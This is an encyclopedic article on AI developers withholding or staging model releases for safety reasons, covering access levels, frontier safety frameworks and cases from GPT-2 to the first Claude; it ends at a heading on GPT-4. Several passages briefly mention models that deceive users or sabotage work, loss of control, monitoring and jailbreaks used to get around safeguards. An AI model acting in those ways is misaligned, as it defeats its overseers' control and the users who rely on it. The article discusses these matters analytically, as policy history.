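# Withholding and Staging the Release of AI Models on Safety Grounds: The Record and the Charge of Marketing

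## What it means to withhold or stage a release

AI developers sometimes withhold a trained model from the public or release it gradually, citing its dangers. The first prominent case was GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI released in stages during 2019. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all held models back since, and by 2026 the dangers they cited included automated cyberattacks, biological weapons and AI systems that escape their makers' control. Critics suspect that a company benefits from calling its own product too dangerous to sell.

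Withholding a model means announcing or acknowledging it while refusing general access. A staged release opens access in planned steps, by model size, user group or capability, with time between steps to look for harm. Either may end in general availability, when any paying customer or member of the public can use the model.

### From internal use to downloadable weights

A trained model is stored as a large file of numbers called weights. Anyone who has the file can run or alter the model without the developer's help or knowledge. Most of what the developer can later observe or undo therefore depends on who has the file.

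The usual picture of the options goes back to Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, looked at the generative systems that developers had publicised between 2018 and 2022 and described six levels of access: fully closed, staged, hosted (a chat window or web page), API access (a customer's own software sends requests to the developer's servers), downloadable, and fully open, where the training data and code come along with the weights. She treated gating, the choice of who gets in, as a separate decision that a developer can combine with several of these. In practice the choices look roughly like this:

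| Option | Who can use the model | What the developer can observe | What the developer can undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Employees | All use, if the company keeps logs | Any access, though not a theft of the weights |
| Named partners | A few organisations under agreement | Traffic on its own servers, but not what partners pass on | Each partner's access |
| Waitlist | Applicants, as the developer admits them | The same traffic, from people it knows less well | Individual accounts, and the pace of admission |
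| Open API or app | Any customer | Requests and answers, largely through automated filters | Accounts, filters, or the whole service |
| Downloadable weights | Anyone with the hardware | Almost nothing | Nothing |

Downloadable weights differ in kind from the options above. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out that the developer of a closed model can still update the safety filters, revoke access, watch for suspicious patterns or shut the system down. The developer can do none of these with an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes weaker tools that remain, including methods for inferring which base model a variant descends from and watermarks in the weights that identify a copy even after someone has modified it. A determined user can defeat both, but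 they make anonymous misuse harder.

The intermediate steps can also fail to keep a model restricted. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion on a hosted service before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked 12 days later. Solaiman warned that gating works poorly for anything downloadable, because researchers in the same circles share files and passwords without the developer seeing it.

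*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between a model being available and being accessible. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was available to everyone, but running it on one's own machines took at least $200,000 worth of graphics processors, even in compressed form. People with no technical skill, including malicious ones, can use a closed model through a good chat window. A more open release is therefore not always more dangerous. A hosted model may reach far more would-be abusers than a downloadable one, although its developer can watch them and cut them off.

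The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds a level of access that matters for safety, fine-tuning through an API, which lets customers retrain the model for their own purposes while the weights stay on the developer's servers. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes matching access to the user's need and responsibility. Under this proposal, the most capable systems would stay behind hosted interfaces or access agreements with identity checks, logs and revocation, and nobody should build or deploy a system above a certain capability.

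### Three dangers, three remedies

The right level of access to a model depends on what the developer fears. People may misuse the model, for example to break into computers or make a biological weapon. The model itself may misbehave, by deceiving its users or sabotaging work they rely on. Or its abilities may become widely available before the people who must defend against them are ready. Developers often cite these risks together, but a measure that addresses one may do nothing about another.

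Preventing misuse requires safeguards, which are measures around the model that detect and block dangerous requests. Anthropic (2026) keeps on its policy page a 2024 plan with four layers of them. Access controls adjust the protection to the user. Classifiers, which are smaller models that screen text, check requests and answers in real time. Slower monitoring reviews them afterwards, and a response team patches jailbreaks, the methods people use to get around the other layers. The plan also allows looser safeguards for partners who need them, for example for safety testing, after a check of their trustworthiness and the benefit of their intended use. Trusted access programmes apply the same idea by giving vetted users a model, or a less restricted version of it, that the public cannot use. If the concern is misuse, the developer can lift the restriction once the safeguards hold up under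 attack. None of this works for open weights, because anyone who has the file can remove the safeguards.

Keeping a model from the public does much less to prevent misbehaviour by the model itself than to prevent misuse. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says misuse depends on a developer's safeguards and how it tests them, while loss of control depends on how carefully the developer trains the model, how well it can look inside the model, and whether it is willing to hold the model back when something looks wrong. Amodei runs Anthropic, so he is an interested party, but the distinction is sound. A company that withholds a misbehaving model but lets it write code and run experiments in-house is still using it, arguably in the worst possible place. The remedies are better training, close monitoring and limits on internal use. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO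 reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Anthropic plans to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research into more capable ones. This restricts the company's own staff, and customers might never notice it.

Finally, defenders need a head start. A flaw in widely used software is dangerous until someone finds and patches it, and a model that finds flaws quickly helps whichever side gets it first. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds and exploits software flaws with little human help, before other firms and researchers could get anything comparable. This head start lasts only until other developers catch up, and Anthropic can't extend it by improving its own filters. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) cites a finding by the UK's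 AI Security Institute that two Chinese models performed about as well on cyber tasks as American models from four to seven months earlier.

Comparing the danger a developer describes with the restriction it chooses can help show whether the danger explains the restriction. If a developer warns that its model may misbehave but restricts only outside customers, or cites defenders' needs but gives the model to firms with nothing to defend, the stated reason does not explain what it did.

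### How safety frameworks tie release to tests

Developers have tried to settle some of these decisions in advance. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve companies with a published safety policy. The policies share a basic approach, in which the company names a capability that would make severe harm possible, tests its models for it, and promises certain protections once a model has it. These policies began as voluntary promises but have since served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

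Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, shows how this works. Google identifies the main ways a model could cause severe harm and defines a Critical Capability Level as the minimum capability a model would need to make one of them possible. Its misuse levels cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and large-scale manipulation. Early-warning tests have an alert threshold, so that staff know a model is approaching a level before it gets there. Google runs the full assessment before a new frontier model's first external deployment, though it may skip this for low-risk deployments, such as a trial with a few trusted testers. It can release a model that has reached a misuse level once it judges that its protections have reduced the remaining risk to an acceptable level. For misuse levels, this condition applies only to external deployment,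 but for models that could automate AI research, it also applies to high-risk use inside the company. Google makes all these judgments itself, and the commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticizes the document for its limited external accountability.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 2, tracks three areas of capability, including biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and uses two capability levels. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines High capability as enough to amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical capability as enough to open unprecedented new ones. A High model needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and a Critical one also needs them during development, because it could be dangerous before release. The essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that OpenAI had not worked out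 what it would do at the Critical level, which leaves the commitment weak where it matters most. The question became a practical one on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released.

Anthropic has moved furthest from fixed rules. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of its policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next capability level. Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026, arguing that if one careful developer stops while careless ones carry on, the careless ones set the pace and the world may be less safe. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, separates what the company plans to do regardless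 of others from what it recommends to the whole industry but will not commit to doing alone. It commits Anthropic to delay if the company has a clear lead with a "highly capable" model and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It also commits Anthropic to delay if every competitor with such a model can make that argument and Anthropic's own protections lag behind theirs. Beyond these two cases, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing.

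The policy has thresholds for known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research, but none for cyberattacks. None of these thresholds requires Anthropic to withhold a model because of its hacking ability, so that decision is at the company's discretion.

"Highly capable" means past the automated-research threshold, which is hard to measure. One way to meet it is for AI progress to run at twice the earlier rate, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research. Anthropic gives an example: if computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, effective scale grows 9-fold. Doubling the rate fits two such years into one, for growth of 9 × 9, or 81-fold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a securities filing of 10 November 2026 in which Anthropic declared the threshold met,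 based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. This is compatible with what Anthropic had written a day earlier in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 (the developer's published report on a model's capabilities, tests and risks), which was that the model did not meet the threshold, though with some uncertainty. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

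All three companies' frameworks also allow a restriction to end because of what rivals do, even if no one has made the model safer. Google weighs whether similarly capable models with few protections are already public, in which case its own release adds little risk. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another lab releases a high-risk system, according to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025). Anthropic's duty to delay ends when it loses its lead over competitors.

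### The dispute, and five questions

The marketing charge is that a developer calls its model dangerous mainly to gain attention, customers, investment or political influence. In a typical exchange in October 2026, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin published a list of nine things Anthropic had done over the previous year, including a vast computing deal and changes to its safety commitments. 新智元's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026) presented the list to Chinese readers as implying that the company only wanted to win the race to superintelligence. Amodei answered with nine decisions that he said had lost Anthropic revenue or part of its lead. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reported the most striking one, that the company had held Mythos back for four months. Neither list does much to establish Anthropic's motives, because one act can serve both safety and commercial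 interests. Solaiman had already noted that competition, intellectual property or concern about misuse may lead developers to keep back the details others would need to replicate a system, and these reasons look the same from the outside.

Motives are hard to observe. The following questions concern things that usually leave a trace.

1. Did the developer specify the danger and measure it? A score on a named test can turn out to be wrong, which is what makes it worth something. A warning that a model is simply too powerful risks nothing. OpenAI's statement about Astra falls in between: it named a category and a published threshold, but the finding was that the company could not rule the danger out.

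2. Could outsiders check the claim? The restriction itself gets in the way here. External researchers without access to Mythos Preview had to make do with public models. METR did see private data from Anthropic, on terms that let the company redact non-public information from the published review.

3. What did the restriction cost the developer, and what did it earn? Amodei wrote that even a six-week delay is "very substantial" when American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Any such loss has to be set against publicity, goodwill and a stronger hand with lawmakers, which are much harder to price.

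4. How soon did others have the same capability? In August 2025 OpenAI found its own open-weight model gpt-oss-120b only 1.2 percentage points behind its best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge. When the gap is that small, withholding the closed model buys little. It doesn't follow that the warning was false, since a real danger can also spread quickly.

5. What ended the restriction? Safeguards may have passed their tests, or defenders may have finished patching. A rival may have launched something similar, the weights may have leaked, or the company may have dropped the model altogether. An ending that answers the original worry counts in the developer's favour. If access opens the week a competitor launches, with the safeguards unchanged, the developer has more explaining to do, even where its own framework allows it.

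## OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, then a non-profit research company, announced GPT-2 but did not release the best version. GPT-2 predicts the next word of a text, adds it, and predicts again, so it can extend a prompt of a sentence or two into a page. OpenAI trained it on 8 million web pages, collected from links that users of the discussion site Reddit had voted up. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as OpenAI's previous model.

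OpenAI announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications* (2019), and released with it a technical paper, the weights of a much smaller version and the code for generating text with that version. It held back the larger weights, the training code and the dataset "due to our concerns about malicious applications of the technology". OpenAI was worried that people would use language models to "generate deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale", and it listed four such uses: writing misleading news articles, impersonating people online, filling social media with abusive or faked posts, and automating spam and phishing. All four are misuse by people, and OpenAI raised no concern in the announcement that GPT-2 itself might misbehave.

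OpenAI had measured GPT-2's ability but not its danger. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting a word from a long passage, GPT-2 scored a perplexity of 8.6, compared with a previous best of 99 and a human score of 1 or 2. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better.) OpenAI's staff chose the sample stories by hand. They said that about half the outputs on familiar subjects were reasonable, and that the blunders included fires burning under water. None of this showed how much cheaper GPT-2 would make a disinformation campaign or whether readers would believe what it wrote, and OpenAI could only argue that such harms were plausible.

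OpenAI called the decision an experiment, writing "we are not sure that it is the right decision today", and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model. It believed that withholding would limit how many did so at first and give people time to discuss the consequences. It promised to return to the subject in six months. Three of the seven people who signed the post, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, are now at Anthropic, and Anthropic's critics cited GPT-2 as a precedent in 2026.

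### Who said "too dangerous to release"

OpenAI's announcement did not contain the phrase "too dangerous to release", but headlines used it the same day. Slashdot's *New AI Fake Text Generator May Be Too Dangerous To Release* relayed a Guardian story whose headline attributed that judgement to the model's creators. The story's opening was closer to OpenAI's announcement, saying that the company was departing from its usual practice to allow more time for discussion. A day later, *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* (Cockburn, 2019) in the Independent dropped the "may be". The BBC's *Researchers create 'malicious' writing AI* (Lee, 2019) applied the word "malicious" to the software, whereas OpenAI had written of malicious applications.

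OpenAI contributed to the press coverage. It discussed the decision with reporters, and the Guardian got to test the system, which plausibly continued the first line of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and made up quotes from politicians. Most researchers who wanted to examine the full model could not. Still, Clark mostly told the press how little OpenAI knew. According to BetaNews' *Fake news*, he said that the company had to experiment to learn what such models could do, and that many people outside it were better at imagining malicious uses.

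The stronger claim, that GPT-2 was "too dangerous to release", persisted. The Next Web covered the last stage in November under the headline *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019), and seven years later gu-log's *Karpathy Trained GPT-2 for Just $72* (2026) still attributed the words to OpenAI. A fair paraphrase would be that OpenAI thought the model might be dangerous enough to justify a wait, which is much easier to defend and harder to refute.

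### The objections of February 2019

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research and teaching group fast.ai, had helped develop some of the methods behind models like GPT-2. The day after the announcement, Howard (2019) wrote in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that academic language researchers had reacted largely negatively. They complained that GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it only to create hype.

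Howard accepted the fact behind the complaint about novelty, that GPT-2 was mainly a bigger version of a model the same team had published months before. But Howard argued that the hard part of a technology is often showing that a problem can be solved at all, and said that every layperson Howard had spoken to was amazed. Zelikman (2019) answered the complaint with test scores in *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, an essay in the online magazine The Gradient. Besides the jump on LAMBADA, GPT-2 beat the best earlier model on a set of Wikipedia articles, with a perplexity of 17.48 against 18.3, even though only the earlier model had trained specifically on that set. Most of the gain came from more data and computing power, which Zelikman thought worth knowing in itself because the improvement showed no sign of levelling off. The complaint about novelty has held up least well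 of all the objections, since scaling up known designs drove much of the field's progress in the following years.

The charge of hype is harder to settle. Howard thought that good-faith critics would have to engage with what OpenAI's researchers had already written about misuse. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* was a long report on the subject, and its lead author had since joined OpenAI and taken a large part in the decision. In its charter, published nearly a year before GPT-2, OpenAI had also predicted that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less. So the company did not invent the policy to suit the model, and it had no GPT-2 product to sell. But it did stand to gain attention and recruits, and the section on its release strategy ended with a job advertisement. The earlier documents make a pure stunt unlikely, though they are little evidence of how welcome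 the publicity was.

In *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, Hugh Zhang (2019), an editor at The Gradient, took the risk of misuse seriously but still argued for releasing the model. Zhang distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as photo editing. Society has to restrict access to nuclear weapons because knowing about them does not protect anyone, but a deception loses most of its power once people know it is possible. Stalin could erase enemies from photographs because few people knew that photographs could be altered, whereas Photoshop has been widely available for decades and has done little damage. On this view, secrecy about a text generator preserves the ignorance that makes it dangerous. Zhang also feared that other laboratories would copy OpenAI's secrecy, and that nobody could verify the results without the model. If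 OpenAI wanted a short delay, Zhang wanted it to commit to a release date.

Zelikman replied that awareness helps much less with text. People use writing to tell each other nearly everything, and a reader who knows that any comment might be fake still can't tell which ones are. Zelikman mainly feared astroturfing, the faking of grassroots support. During the American fight over net neutrality, near-identical wording exposed a large number of fake comments to the regulator, and a model like GPT-2 could make each comment different. It wouldn't matter that GPT-2 became inconsistent over several paragraphs (Zhang had noticed that the unicorns in OpenAI's showcase story have first one horn and then four), because a fake comment needs only a few sentences. Zelikman could think only of unpleasant remedies. Sites could verify every user and end anonymity, or people could withdraw into groups they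 already trusted.

Another argument was that release is the best defence. Howard estimated the cost of a copy. The previous model had needed 8 graphics processors for a month, and GPT-2 had ten times the parameters, which suggested 80 processors for a month, or about $50,000 of rented computing, perhaps double that with trial and error. Alternatively, someone could buy 8 processors for about $20,000 and finish in ten months. Howard thought the most likely serious abuser was a foreign government, which could easily afford this, while the people who would have to detect and answer its propaganda often could not. On the other hand, withholding the model gave at least a couple of months to prepare. Howard compared immediate release to publishing a zero-day vulnerability, a software flaw unknown to those who maintain the software, and did not want that to become normal in AI. Howard's answer on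 whether OpenAI should release the model was "Frankly, I don't know."

Much of this disagreement depends on who the attacker is. Zelikman conceded that withholding the weights does not hinder a state with $100,000 to spend. But it does hinder spammers, trolls and small-time fraudsters, who appear in OpenAI's list of misuses at least as prominently as states.

### What OpenAI learned between the stages

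OpenAI announced no release schedule in February. In May it adopted two mechanisms, staged release and sharing the larger versions with selected partners. It also corrected its parameter counts (for example, February's "117M" model became 124M), and the table uses the corrected figures.

| Date in 2019 | Largest public version | Released with it | Still held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | Technical paper, code for generating text | Larger weights, training code, dataset |
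| May | 355 million | About 250,000 sample outputs per model and setting, part of the training text, a basic detector | 774 million and 1.5 billion, except for partners |
| 20 August | 774 million | Technical report, a model agreement for sharing with partners | 1.5 billion, except for partners |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | Code, a stronger detector | Most of the training text |

OpenAI said it released the 355-million-parameter version in May because it was substantially less risky than the largest version and many others could already train a model as good. OpenAI was therefore considering what its rivals could do from the first release of a larger version.

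Most of the evidence from the later stages is in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), which OpenAI published in August and revised in November. Four institutions studied the models under agreements with OpenAI. Cornell University studied whether people believe generated text, and the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism studied what extremists could do with it. The University of Oregon looked for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin tested whether detectors still work after someone fine-tunes a model.

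At Cornell, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain asked people whether news articles were credible. In one group, 72% found the GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the New York Times. A person had generated samples and picked some of them, as a propagandist would, so the 72% figure reflects a human working with the model rather than its raw output. OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* that such results made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models". In the same post, it announced the release of the 774-million-parameter version.

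A later Cornell survey compared the sizes, with 200 respondents for each. On a ten-point credibility scale, the 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the largest 6.91. The bigger of the two increases came with the 774-million version, which OpenAI had released in August. OpenAI treated the small final increase as a reason to release the largest model. This is a reasonable way to measure added harm, since the 774-million version was already public. But if a developer judges each release only against the one before, many small increases can add up to a large one without the developer ever asking whether the total is acceptable.

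Detection went less well. In August, OpenAI reported that automatic detectors were accurate in the low to mid-90s percent range, and estimated that a useful one would need 99.9% or more. By November, its own detector caught about 95% of the largest model's output. Most text online comes from people, so even a small error rate can produce many false alarms. Suppose a machine wrote 100 of every 10,000 posts on a site, and the detector is right 95% of the time about both kinds. It would catch 95 of the machine-written posts but also flag 495 human ones, so people would have written about five in six of the flagged posts. At 99.9%, it would wrongly flag about ten. OpenAI concluded that detection would also need human judgement and metadata (information about where a post came from).

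The extremism researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on four ideologies (white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism) and showed that it could then produce propaganda for each. They didn't show that any extremist group was trying this, or that the propaganda would win converts.

OpenAI also looked for actual misuse of GPT-2. It reported finding none in August, and in November it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no code, instructions or actual cases. A developer cannot watch what people do with weights they have downloaded, so OpenAI could find only misuse that people discussed or failed to hide, and it admitted that it could not know of every threat. The November result still has some value as evidence, because the 774-million-parameter version had been public for eleven weeks by then.

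### The copies

By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. None had published a 1.5-billion-parameter version, and some developers of similar systems had adopted OpenAI's approach. Hugging Face declined to release a large GPT-2 model of its own. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington built Grover, which generates and detects fake news, and initially withheld its largest versions. The Israeli company AI21 Labs released only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator.

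Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, built a full-size copy of GPT-2 and nearly released it. *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* describes the work, which took about 200 hours and cost €600–800 in cloud fees, on top of a large amount of free computing from a Google research programme. In June, Leahy announced that he would release the model on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. An hour's talk with Clark and two colleagues at OpenAI did not change his mind, but a conversation with Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety non-profit, did. *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a forum post named after Leahy's second essay, recounts that he still stood by most of his original case for release. He was persuaded by the argument that release would set a bad precedent, because someone will one day build something truly dangerous,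 and by then researchers need to be used to respecting each other's safety concerns, even mistaken ones.

Leahy's decision to withhold his copy turned out to be symbolic, because the copy was weaker than the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI had already released. OpenAI had not published its training code or all its settings, so Leahy had to guess several of the settings. Withholding those details therefore made the model somewhat harder for a student working alone to copy.

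In August 2019, soon after OpenAI released its 774-million-parameter model, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen put the weights of their own 1.5-billion-parameter version online. The two were master's students at Brown University with no experience in language modelling. They adapted the published training code of Grover and rebuilt the dataset from Reddit links. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, the figure Howard gave in February, though Google supplied computing to them. Their model reached perplexities similar to OpenAI's on most tests. They argued that so many people could do the same that secrecy offered little protection, and that defenders needed large models to recognise machine-written text. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, lists the episode as evidence that a skilled bad actor with enough computing power could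 also have made a copy.

OpenAI's delay kept the public from downloading a model of roughly the full GPT-2's quality for about six months. Grover's developers had withheld their largest weights, but the code they released was enough for others to reproduce GPT-2. Such a restriction depends on what every group with a similar system releases, including groups that are trying to be careful.

For roughly the last two months of the staged release, OpenAI was withholding a model when similar ones were already public. In November it acknowledged that larger language models had come out since August, but said it had kept to its plan in order to give the field "a test case of a full staged release process". It also said it wanted to help people detect GPT-2's output, because detectors trained on text from larger models had proved more accurate. Howard and the Brown students had made a similar argument.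 By then the evidence on detection and extremist use was, if anything, worrying. The case for release rested on the small gain in credibility and the absence of known misuse, at a time when others had already caught up.

### Which of the harms arrived

The first good demonstration of Zelikman's fear used GPT-2 and came about a week before the final release. In late October 2019 Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, had a GPT-2 program write and submit 1,001 comments to a US government consultation on Medicaid in Idaho, more than half of all those received. In a survey, people did no better than chance at telling them from human ones. Weiss told the officials and withdrew the comments, so this was an experiment rather than an attack, but it worked with a model that OpenAI had already judged safe enough to publish.

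Wider misuse came years later, with better systems. In 2023 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, identified 49 sites that chatbots seemed to be writing almost entirely. The same year the security firm SlashNext described WormGPT, a tool for writing phishing emails whose seller said it ran on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter open-weight model from 2021. GPT-J came from EleutherAI, a volunteer group that Leahy had co-founded. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had shut down five covert influence operations that used its models to write posts and comments, and that none had gained a meaningfully larger audience as a result. In its 2019 list, OpenAI had thus largely anticipated what people would try, but not which model they would use. Evidence of damage from machine-written propaganda has so far been harder to find than evidence that such propaganda exists.

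Clark has come to much the same view. Looking back in *Import AI 375*, Clark (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, wrote of "very confident claims" about safety and policy, which is harsher than the announcement's hedged text deserves. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, quotes Clark's argument that harms forecast from a good understanding of a technology do eventually arrive, but that forecasters have a poor record of predicting when, at what scale and how severely. Such forecasts are therefore a shaky basis for present policy. According to the longer extract in *GPT2 Five Years On*, Clark had grown wary of licences for AI developers and of rules that make it harder to release open models, because governments seldom give up powers once they have them. Clark still fully endorsed one recommendation from 2019, that governments should monitor what AI systems can do and how they spread.

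The cost of training a GPT-2 model also fell quickly. In May 2024, software by the researcher Andrej Karpathy could train the smallest version in 90 minutes for $20 (Willison, 2024). By January 2026, Karpathy could train a model on par with the full GPT-2 in three hours for about $73, compared with an original cost to OpenAI of $43,000, according to gu-log. Nobody could have kept such a model scarce for long, but OpenAI could choose how to use the first months. It used them for surveys, partnerships and a detector that it said was not accurate enough to rely on alone.

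## Image, voice and chat models held back from 2020 to 2024

OpenAI never published the weights of its next text generator, GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. In June 2020 it began renting the model out through an API with a waiting list. Over the next four years most of the large developers held back a chatbot, an image generator or a program that copies voices, but few of these decisions drew nearly as much attention as the one about GPT-2.

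### GPT-3 and the move to rented models

OpenAI later told a US government agency that GPT-3 had reopened the question of how to release a model, because it was much more capable than any earlier language model. Tests in the GPT-3 paper gave some support to the worry, as people could tell the model's short news articles from human ones only 52% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%.

When OpenAI (2020) announced its API, it listed three reasons for not publishing the weights, with safety last. Selling access would pay for research, most people could not run models that large, and the API let OpenAI respond to misuse, which it could not do with GPT-2. An API serves both safety and revenue, because the company controls access and can use that control to block spammers and charge customers.

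OpenAI reviewed each app built on GPT-3 before it went live. It preferred constrained uses, such as those where a person checked the output, to tools that let anyone generate unlimited text. But the waiting list restricted developers much more than readers of the model's output. In September 2020 OpenAI licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in its own products. By March 2021 more than 300 apps used the model, according to VentureBeat.

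OpenAI ended the waiting list on 18 November 2021. OpenAI (2021) credited its progress on safeguards, including models that followed instructions better and a free content filter. It still banned adult content because its system could not reliably tell harmful material from acceptable material. Rivalry may have affected the timing, since AI21 Labs had opened a model of similar size to developers in August. But OpenAI had also added safeguards since the start and had watched people use the model. Reviewing its first two years of API use, OpenAI reported that misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most. It had concentrated on disinformation but also found spam for dubious medical products and people role-playing racist fantasies.

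### LaMDA and Google's reputation

Google had working chatbots well before ChatGPT. In January 2020 it described one called Meena and declined to offer even a research demo, citing safety and bias. In *LaMDA*, its May 2021 announcement of a chatbot of the same name, Google warned that language models can absorb biases, mirror hateful speech and repeat misleading information, and that people can misuse even a carefully trained one.

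By January 2022 Google had trained LaMDA to look facts up in an external system and had collected ratings of its answers. Training brought the quality of its conversation close to that of people, but it remained below them on safety and on groundedness, meaning whether reliable sources support what it states. That August Google began admitting small groups of Americans to an app called AI Test Kitchen, as SiliconANGLE's *Google begins rolling out its AI Test Kitchen machine learning app* (2022) reported. The app offered narrow demos rather than open conversation. In one that Google (2022) described, the user named a place and LaMDA suggested ways to imagine exploring it.

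OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Within weeks, Google's staff asked at a company meeting whether Google had missed its chance. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, and Jeff Dean, the head of AI, replied that a company of Google's size had to move "conservatively" because of the "reputational risk", according to The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT*. They worried about answers that sounded right but were wrong. The fear was reasonable, since Meta had just taken down the demo of Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days of criticism over its fluent nonsense.

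Google soon became less cautious. In January 2023 the New York Times described an internal presentation in which Google proposed to "recalibrate" the risk it would accept and to speed up its product reviews. On 6 February Pichai (2023), in *An important next step on our AI journey*, announced Bard, a chatbot built on a lightweight version of LaMDA, and opened it to selected testers. An advertisement for Bard contained a mistake about the James Webb Space Telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Google still opened a public waiting list on 21 March, in what Fortune (2023) described as an attempt to counter Microsoft's early lead.

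Google had not fixed the flaw it cited in December. In *Try Bard and share your feedback*, it admitted that Bard could state falsehoods with confidence, and an example in the post gave a houseplant the wrong scientific name. Google had added some protections, such as a cap on the number of exchanges in a conversation. In April 2026, Pichai said that the internal version of LaMDA had been "a lot more toxic" and that Google had a higher bar for quality, PPC Land reported. Both may be true, but neither explains why Google was ready to launch ten weeks after ChatGPT when it had not been ready in the previous eighteen months.

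### The first Claude

Anthropic did not announce at the time that it was withholding the first Claude. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), published on 8 March 2023, three months after ChatGPT's release, the company wrote that it had trained the model in spring 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research rather than release it. It said it was now deploying Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed.

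The best independent account is Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic*, a 2024 Time magazine article based on three days at the company. Perrigo dates the decision to withhold Claude to the summer of 2022, when Anthropic had about 50 employees and ChatGPT's release was about three months away. Amodei feared that releasing Claude would set off a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. No test of Claude could have measured this danger, because it depended on how other developers would react. Once another company had started the race, withholding Claude could no longer prevent it, so the reason for the restriction was gone. Anthropic launched Claude in March 2023.

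Perrigo writes that the decision "likely cost Anthropic billions of dollars", but gives no calculation. According to NDTV, Amodei said in February 2026 that it was "very commercially expensive" and had probably cost the company the lead in consumer AI. Amodei has an interest in saying so, and nobody knows whether such a small company could have handled ChatGPT's level of demand. Still, Anthropic does seem to have lost ground. A Reuters investigation, published as Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI* (2026), found that it then spent about three years catching up with OpenAI.

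The benefit to the world is less clear. Amodei estimates that it "probably" gained a few months. But according to Reuters, OpenAI had been considering releasing a chat assistant in March 2023, until its chief executive, Sam Altman, heard rumours of Anthropic's project in mid-November 2022. Altman ordered staff to ship a chatbot as fast as possible, and ChatGPT came out two weeks later. A New York Times column by Kevin Roose, reposted by Picciano (2023), gives a similar account of the order. If the Reuters account is right, news of an unreleased model brought the race forward by more than three months. Amodei's few months are therefore a gain only compared with a release in the summer of 2022. If Anthropic had kept its project secret, the race might have started even later.

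The marketing charge fits this case poorly, because a company that wanted publicity for its restraint would have announced it, and Anthropic didn't. In October 2023, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, examined language model releases as possible costly signals, meaning statements or actions that hurt the sender if it backs down. A decision that the public doesn't know about can't signal anything to the public, so in 2022 Anthropic mostly lost out by holding back. Perrigo reports that many people in AI safety later trusted Amodei more because of the decision, though critics replied that Anthropic adds to the competitive pressure simply by building such models.

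### Seven months with GPT-4

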